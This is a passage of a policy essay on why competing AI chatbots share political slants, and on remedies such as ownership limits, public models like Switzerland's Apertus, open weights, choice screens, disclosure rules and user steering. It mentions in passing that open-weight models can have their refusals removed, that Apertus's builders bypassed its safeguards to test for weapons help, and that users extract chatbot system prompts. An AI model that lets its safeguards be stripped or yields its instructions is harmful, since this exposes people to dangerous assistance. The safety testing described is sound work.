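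A shared supplier makes it plausible that companies use similar raters, but it is weak evidence that those raters follow the same rules for political answers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes separate project documents for each of the three companies, including at least seven instruction manuals for Google. Its examples concern complex questions and expressive speech, so they reveal little about how raters judge political answers.

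Training on identical human ratings would not give all models the same values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score a chatbot's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words linked to "agency", roughly ambition and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words linked to "communion", roughly warmth and belonging. The difference remained when the rating data and training method were identical. So some variety survives post-training, but a model that a small company builds on Llama also takes on some of Llama's values.

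Developers can also copy a rival more directly by training on its model's answers, a method called distillation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training smaller open-weight models on closed models' answers as common practice. If the rival's model always presents rent control as a mistake, the model trained on its answers will probably learn to do so too, even if nobody at the second company has an opinion on the policy.

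*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to measure how much models had copied from one another. It looked for contradictions in models' statements about their own identity and for answers that closely resembled another model's. Most of the well-known models it tested showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as the exceptions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because training on similar web text could also produce similar answers.

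### Shared methods and outside pressure

The leading companies also build similar neural networks and train them in the same stages. These methods can turn a small shared lean into near-total agreement, even though they are not political in themselves. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer about the minimum wage and 40% prefer another. A model trained to give the higher-scoring answer may give the first one almost every time, rather than 60% of the time. Ten companies could hire different raters, find a similar majority, and end up with models that give the same answer.

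Jiang and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, 25 per item, and found that AI graders matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed. They argue that current training tends to assume a single idea of quality, which leaves little room for answers that a minority would prefer.

Legal and commercial pressure could also make different companies' models more alike. Developers that sell to schools, banks and government agencies all have reason to avoid answers that offend any of those customers. But this pressure explains shared caution better than shared opinions. DeepSeek and Baidu, for example, refuse many of the same questions because they face the same Chinese rules. In Barmettler's study, however, models from developers in five countries with different laws gave very similar answers to the questionnaire. Answers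 were also very similar between companies that give their models away and companies that sell access. If law or sales were the main cause, those groups should have differed more.

Researchers cannot yet say how much each cause contributes, because the largest companies do not publish their training data or rating guides. Grok's results on PoliticsBench suggest that a company that tries can at least partly overcome the shared causes. But on the Swiss questionnaire, Grok was in the same small area as the other models.

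### Why counting models misleads

If five models share most of their errors, asking all five is not much better than asking one. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent voices a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula compares the group's average answer with an average of independent answers. Adding models tends to cancel out independent errors, but it doesn't remove shared ones.

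If the correlation r were, say, 0.6, five models would be equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent models. Ten would be equivalent to about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 would be enough to match that limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent models with the same individual accuracy.

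Other studies of AI graders give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 graders to check product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between graders from the same model family and still 0.34 between graders from different families. *RoPoLL* (2026) used 13 graders on collections of chatbot answers. The table applies the formula to each study.

| Case | Number of models or graders | Average correlation | Effective number | Most that any number could reach |
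|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *RoPoLL*, answers scored by people | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| *RoPoLL*, answers scored by GPT-4 | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

These correlations come from grading tasks, so they don't measure political variety. The average can also hide an important exception. If four of five models are identical and the fifth is completely independent, the average correlation is 0.6 and the formula gives 1.5. Yet a user who knew which model was different could get two independent opinions by consulting it and one of the others. One independent model can therefore be more useful than a dozen new companies' models that resemble the market leader's.

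It is hard to know when a dissenting model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### How sensible choices can reduce variety

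People and companies may still have good reasons to choose the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) uses a mathematical model of companies competing to hire the same applicants to show how this can leave everyone worse off.

Each company can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than any one recruiter, but every company that uses it gets the same ranking. Recruiters make independent mistakes. The companies then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest applicant still available on its own list.

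In a simplified example of the problem, two companies each hire one person. One applicant is worth 100 to the company that hires her, and the others are worth nothing. A recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her too low for either company to reach her.

| Choices | First company's average gain | Second company's average gain | Total |
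|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 32.5 | 85 |
| Both use the algorithm | 35 | 35 | 70 |

If both companies rely on recruiters, one of them hires the applicant unless both recruiters miss her, which happens 25% of the time. If the first company switches to the algorithm, its gain rises from 37.5 to 52.5 and the second company's falls to 32.5. The second can then raise its gain to 35 by switching too. Each switch benefits the company that makes it, but both companies end up with less than the 37.5 they started with, because no recruiter separately assesses the applicant when the algorithm misses her.

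The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, three companies each get 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 with recruiters. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is a different Kleinberg) proves that a broad class of such markets always achieves at least half of the best possible result. The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if the rankings are systematically biased, which is the kind of error that matters most with political slant.

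Political arguments differ from job applicants because many people can use the same one. Users therefore don't compete for arguments, but the loss of variety is larger. Suppose ten journalists are looking for the best objection to a new tax, and each has a 50% chance of finding it alone. If they work independently, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one finds it. If all ten ask the same model, which finds it 70% of the time, there is a 30% chance that none of them finds it. Using the model is a sensible choice for each journalist, because it raises their own chance from 50% to 70%, but it makes readers more likely to miss the argument.

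### When agreement is justified

Models should agree on facts such as how many people voted in an election, so similarity alone is not a fault. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Researchers can't mark answers about values right or wrong, so they need another comparison. Well-informed people disagree about the death penalty. If nearly every model takes the same side, the facts alone probably don't explain it. Barmettler's comparison with politicians is useful because members of the same party know the issues well and still differ from each other more than the models do.

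Models can also agree partly because they judge well and partly because they share errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. But 20 careful human recruiters would also reject many of the same people, because some applicants don't fit the job. The gap therefore overstates the harm, although an applicant whom every model misjudges in the same way would still be rejected by every employer.

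Shared errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence for an answer, even when the answer is correct. When all nine models in Kohli's study gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right almost every time they agreed. Someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a tax cut paid for itself, and gets the same answer from all three, therefore has less evidence for it than three independent sources would provide.

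Models can give similar answers without hiding disagreement from users. If every chatbot set out the best cases for and against the death penalty, each user would hear both sides. The danger would then be that users miss any argument all the chatbots leave out.

### How each policy affects the sameness

A balance mandate with one official test would give every developer the same target. If the test recognised three positions on school vouchers, companies would train their models to present those three, and a fourth could disappear from all of them. Any mistake the regulator made in the test would carry over to every model, and a government that wanted to change what the public heard would only need to revise the test.

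The two *RoPoLL* figures are consistent with this worry. The graders agreed more on the collection scored by GPT-4 than on those scored by people, which *RoPoLL* attributes to the graders having learned from similar scoring rules. The collections may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence of what an official test might do.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that if competing models already share a slant, an official standard has little variety to remove. It could even increase the number of views each person hears, because a balanced answer presents two sides, while several models with the same slant present only one. This argument is persuasive for familiar two-sided issues but less so for new or unpopular ideas, which an official standard is most likely to leave out and which a model that differs from the rest might otherwise have mentioned.

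How similar models became would also depend on how the rule was written. Companies could still choose their own facts, arguments and style if they had to treat opposing requests equally, but they would have very little freedom if they had to reproduce an approved list of positions.

Competition alone doesn't impose a single standard, but it also doesn't remove the shared causes of similar values. A new company can save a lot of money by starting from an existing open-weight model, buying ratings from an established supplier and training on a leading model's answers. Each of these shortcuts makes its product more like the others. Competition over accuracy may have the same effect, since the best models share more of their errors. Customers have little reason to resist this similarity, because each is usually better off with the most capable model, even if everyone else uses it too.

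An authority that measures diversity by counting companies would therefore repeat the FCC's mistake with its diversity index, which treated every separately owned outlet as a separate voice. Blocking a merger between two developers adds little variety today if their models already give nearly the same answers, but it does keep one owner from changing both models at once. Musk's changes to Grok, for example, did not alter ChatGPT or Claude.

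## Ways to widen the choice of AI models

Governments can widen the choice of models without judging their output. They can restrict who owns AI companies, support new developers, pay for public models and make it easier for people to switch. They can also require companies to disclose how they steer their models, or encourage them to let users set a model's outlook. All of these policies have drawbacks, and each addresses only some of the causes that make rival models alike.

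### Mergers and cross-holdings

Merger control stops one owner from changing several models at once, but it doesn't stop developers from using the same training text or raters. The burden falls mainly on small developers, which may find it harder to raise money if a larger company cannot buy them later.

Investments connect many AI companies that have never merged. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, although Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. Merger law handles such holdings badly. After looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI but not control.

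A fixed limit would be easier to apply. A law could bar any developer from owning more than 10% of a rival or sitting on its board, and an official could check this from company records. There is little evidence that any of these investors has influenced a model's political answers, so the limit would be a precaution. The limit could cut off money that developers such as Anthropic have used to compete with the largest companies.

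### Computing power and data for new developers

Governments have begun to lend computing power to people who cannot afford their own. The United States has run a pilot programme for researchers since January 2024, and the EU opens some of its public supercomputers to start-ups. This can increase the number of developers, but if a newcomer trains a model on the same web archives that others use, it will probably have similar values to existing models.

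According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must start sharing anonymised search data with rival search engines in January 2027 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest digital platforms. Chatbots that search the web also qualify for the data. It should help a small chatbot find relevant pages, but it could also make chatbots more alike if they all learn what is relevant from the behaviour of Google's users.

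Google has an advantage in collecting web text too. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites research in which only a few per cent of websites, or under 1% in some samples, blocked Google's crawler. Most sites need the visitors Google sends them, but they lose nothing by blocking a newcomer's crawler. In June 2026 the CMA reduced this advantage by giving publishers tools to keep their content out of Google's AI features.

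### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland has built a public model from start to finish. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Swisscom (2025), a partner in the project, reports that the centre gave more than 10 million hours of chip time to Apertus and related research. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth about $20 million, which many governments could afford.

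In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a charter of eleven articles, based on Swiss constitutional traditions, that they wrote to set their model's values on controversial topics. They asked 163 Swiss residents about it, and among those who took a position, an average of 97.3% thought chatbots should follow each article. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because few people would oppose accuracy or preventing harm, and the survey did not cover how the principles should apply to a dispute over immigration.

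The charter also has political content. It tells the model to favour local and decentralised solutions, and "steady, careful steps" over radical change. Many Swiss people would call this common sense, though a revolutionary socialist would see a slant. Because the charter is public, critics can at least read it and object to specific passages.

Apertus also shows how hard it is for a new model to avoid the influences that give AI models similar values. On controversial topics, Alibaba's Qwen scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter, and Apertus was trained to prefer the higher-scoring ones. On uncontroversial topics, the scores came from a model built on Meta's Llama. The training text came largely from the public web. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* found that Apertus had gender and ethnic biases like those of commercial models.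 For example, when asked to describe a single engineer who plays video games, it described a 30-year-old man born in Zurich.

Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative models. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026).

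Apertus's weakness is its quality. An engineer at a Swiss AI company told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions has not yet used it for clients. One of the project's leaders says it isn't meant to compete with the leading commercial models. But a model that few voters use can do little to offset a slant in ChatGPT.

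Apertus may matter more as a model for other developers to build on. In *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Petersen quotes the head of Current AI as saying her organisation built a working product in seven weeks. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* describes other public and non-profit models, including ALIA from Spain and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The Allen Institute gets its computing power from Google and Nvidia, so even a non-profit developer can depend on the companies it offers an alternative to.

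### Open weights

Publishing a model's parameters lets other people change its politics for much less than the cost of training a new model. Developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen do not necessarily release their training code and data. The Apertus team released the code and documented the data as well, so a newspaper or party that dislikes how the model treats taxation can look for the cause in its training text. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, cited this openness as a reason for choosing it. He also said that full openness rules out some data and makes a model less capable.

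Open weights mainly address the sameness that comes from post-training, because an adapted model still starts from what the original learned. They also create a safety risk, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals. The Apertus team therefore bypassed the model's safeguards and tested whether it could help with dangerous weapons.

### Choice screens and transferable chat histories

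Most people keep the browser or search engine that came with their phone, and a built-in AI assistant has the same advantage. Cooper and Arnao point out that Google has agreed to supply Gemini for AI features on iPhones. Many people will therefore use Gemini without choosing it.

Choice screens make people pick a product from a list. The EU has required them for browsers and search engines on phones since March 2024, under a rule that also names virtual assistants. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimates that the rule lowered Google Search's market share by less than 1% and the Chrome browser's by less than 2.5%. But Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, found that from 15 months after the rule began, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads, and 12% higher on Android, than it would otherwise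 have been.

Both findings can be right. If a browser's share doubles from 1% to 2%, its rivals together lose only one percentage point. Chrome is also not the default on iPhones, so its market share is weak evidence of how many people left Apple's own browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data for the more favourable study and employs two of that study's authors, but the large difference between Apple and Android makes sense because Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mostly on new phones.

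For AI, this suggests that a choice screen could keep a small developer in business without changing what most people hear. Turkey shifted more of the search market by acting on defaults. It stopped Google from requiring or paying phone makers to install its search engine exclusively, and Huawei then made Yandex, a Russian search engine, its default. About 10% of the market moved to Yandex because Huawei had chosen it for its users, not because they had compared the two search engines and changed their minds.

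A rival assistant also has to work as well on the phone as the built-in one. The European Commission has ordered Google to let Android users start other assistants by voice and use them to carry out tasks inside apps. Users should begin to benefit in July 2027. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft of this order "well-targeted".

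The final version gave Google more control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google may require rivals to obtain a certificate for five important features, including the ability to act inside apps. Google will run the certification or approve whoever does, with conditions that are hard to measure, such as "advanced reasoning capabilities." Software that can operate someone's phone should be checked for security, but the certification also gives Google a say in which competitors can match Gemini.

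People may also stay with a chatbot because it knows their work, family and earlier questions. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) announced tools for moving this information to Gemini. Users can paste in a summary, written by their old chatbot, of what it knows about them, or upload their full chat history. At launch, Google did not offer these tools in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Since June 2026 British law has required Google to let people transfer their search data to other companies, but that duty does not cover conversations with chatbots.

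Transferring a user's history from one AI model to another could also transfer a political slant. If a user's ChatGPT history shows that they are a keen libertarian, Gemini might adapt to those views from the first conversation, making it less useful for a second opinion. A transfer tool could reduce this by leaving out political views unless the user chose to include them.

### Making companies disclose how they steer models

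In the brief *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, proposes that Congress require the largest developers to publish a "system specification". This would set out the values a company intends its model to have, the company's rules for different kinds of content, and any post-training that shapes the model's answers. Companies would also have to publish their methods and results for tests of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

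Burtell and Mahmood argue that the public should be able to see "where AI companies set the ideological dial", but that the government should not decide this. Customers could then leave a company whose values they disliked, and courts could compare its conduct with its own rules and with its competitors' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave. Burtell and Mahmood say that most companies publish no such document, and that the existing ones are not detailed enough to check whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

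Their best example comes from child safety. Meta's leaked internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the company removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. Their evidence of deliberate political bias is weaker. When an investor suggested to Sam Altman that OpenAI steer ChatGPT towards better policies, Altman thanked him for the "feature request" and said the company would do it, but the exchange may well have been a joke.

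Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see instructions that may have influenced a model's answers, but it doesn't explain everything the model does. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could find a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A few days later, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions, which its prompt didn't explain because it contained no instruction to do so. Burtell and Mahmood identify system prompts as a source of bias, but their list of required disclosures doesn't explicitly include these prompts.

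Companies can object that a government disclosure rule would compel them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to explain how a model treats abortion or transgender rights could face the same objection. A duty to publish an existing system prompt or the score on a named test seems safer, because the company would be disclosing a fact rather than giving its opinion on a disputed subject.

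The trade secret objection is stronger for detailed instructions to raters than for system prompts. The instructions may have taken years to develop, and a competitor could copy them quickly, whereas users often get chatbots to reveal their system prompts. In December 2025 xAI raised both objections in a lawsuit against a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data.

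That law took effect in January 2026, as did another California law that makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm. Kuenzler and Schmid explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation. These duties don't cover system prompts, rating instructions or political test results, which would most help voters judge political slant. US federal purchasing guidance covers some of this material, but the material goes to government agencies, not to the public.

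Disclosure doesn't directly address any of the causes of sameness among models. It could reveal that five companies use the same rating firm, and customers might then look for a sixth company that uses a different one, but few people read such documents. Disclosure could also make companies less frank. The FTC's July proposal may have cited Anthropic so often partly because the company publishes so much about its models. A cautious company might respond by writing rules too vague for officials to quote against it.

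### Letting users set the outlook

Letting users control the viewpoint a model expresses could provide variety without a separate company for every viewpoint. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to represent several value systems.

| Kind of model | What it does with the question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of reasonable positions | Someone must decide which positions are reasonable |
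| Steerable | Answers from the outlook the user requests, such as Catholic or utilitarian | Users may hear only their own side |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would | A user who asks once gets one side by chance |

The distributional model would keep training from turning a modest majority among raters into near-unanimous answers. It suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a voter asking one question. The steerable model comes closest to market pluralism. The Overton model offers internal pluralism and has much the same measurement problem as a balance mandate.

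*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) combines these approaches by pairing a large model with several small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. The large model can summarise comments from all of them or rely on the one that best fits the user's request. A group that feels left out could add its own small model without retraining the large one. But the large model still writes the final answer, so the answer may still reflect its slant.

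Steering also has to work on real questions. A "conservative" setting in ChatGPT could change the model's quiz answers but not the arguments it writes, as happened with Gab's Arya. The default setting would still matter. If people treat it as they treat their default browser, most will never change it.

Kuenzler and Schmid argue that users should have a say in a model's data, training and evaluation, not just its settings, because companies competing only for attention will neglect people's interest in accurate and varied information. To enforce this, they would let authorities act on users' complaints and order changes to a product's design. If a user complained about political slant, an official would have to decide whether the complaint was justified, as the FCC did under the Fairness Doctrine.

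### Comparison with a balance mandate

The table compares these tools with a balance mandate. Its ratings are judgements, because most of the tools have not been used on AI for long enough to measure their effects.

| Policy | Room for official abuse | Ease of enforcement | Effect on candour | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance mandate | High, because officials judge answers | Hard | Can reward vague answers and refusals | More sides in each answer, but perhaps fewer differences between models |
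| Fixed ownership limits | Low | Easy | Little | Stops one owner from changing several models |
| Case-by-case merger review | High, because companies need approval | Moderate | May discourage criticism while a deal is pending | Same as for fixed limits |
| Public models and computing grants | Moderate, through funding | Easy to run | Depends on the funder's independence | Adds developers, but they may copy existing models |
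| Open weights | Low after release | Easy | Lets users remove refusals | Many versions of a few original models |
| Choice screens and access rules | Moderate, because someone decides who qualifies | Technical and slow | Little | Helps small rivals without much reducing the leader's share |
| Disclosure | Moderate, because officials can attack published rules | Easy for documents, hard for behaviour | May make written rules vaguer | Small and indirect |
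| User control | Low if users choose the settings | Hard to check that settings work | Allows frank one-sided answers on request | Large for users who change the default |

One advantage of a balance mandate over the other policies is that it can reach people who use one chatbot, never open its settings and won't read a system specification. Supporters of a mandate can fairly say that the other policies mainly help people who already look for different views. But under a mandate, people who rely on one chatbot will also get any mistakes in the official definition of balance, and will be unlikely to notice them.

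Several of the alternatives give officials leverage over what models say, which weakens the claim that they avoid content regulation. Skydance made its promises about viewpoints at CBS while it needed the FCC's approval for a merger, and an AI company in the same position might make similar promises about its chatbot. Burtell and Mahmood want the executive branch to encourage disclosure through government purchasing, so an administration could be stricter with companies whose politics it disliked. Even a choice screen can serve a government's purposes, as in Russia, where the only two alternatives offered to Google were Russian.

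Governments can limit this leverage but not remove it. A fixed ownership cap leaves less to bargain over than a case-by-case review. A computing programme could award time by lottery among qualified applicants, and a public model could have several years of guaranteed funding and a board that ministers cannot dismiss. Open weights add some protection, because a hostile government could stop paying for the next version of Apertus but could not take back copies people had already downloaded.
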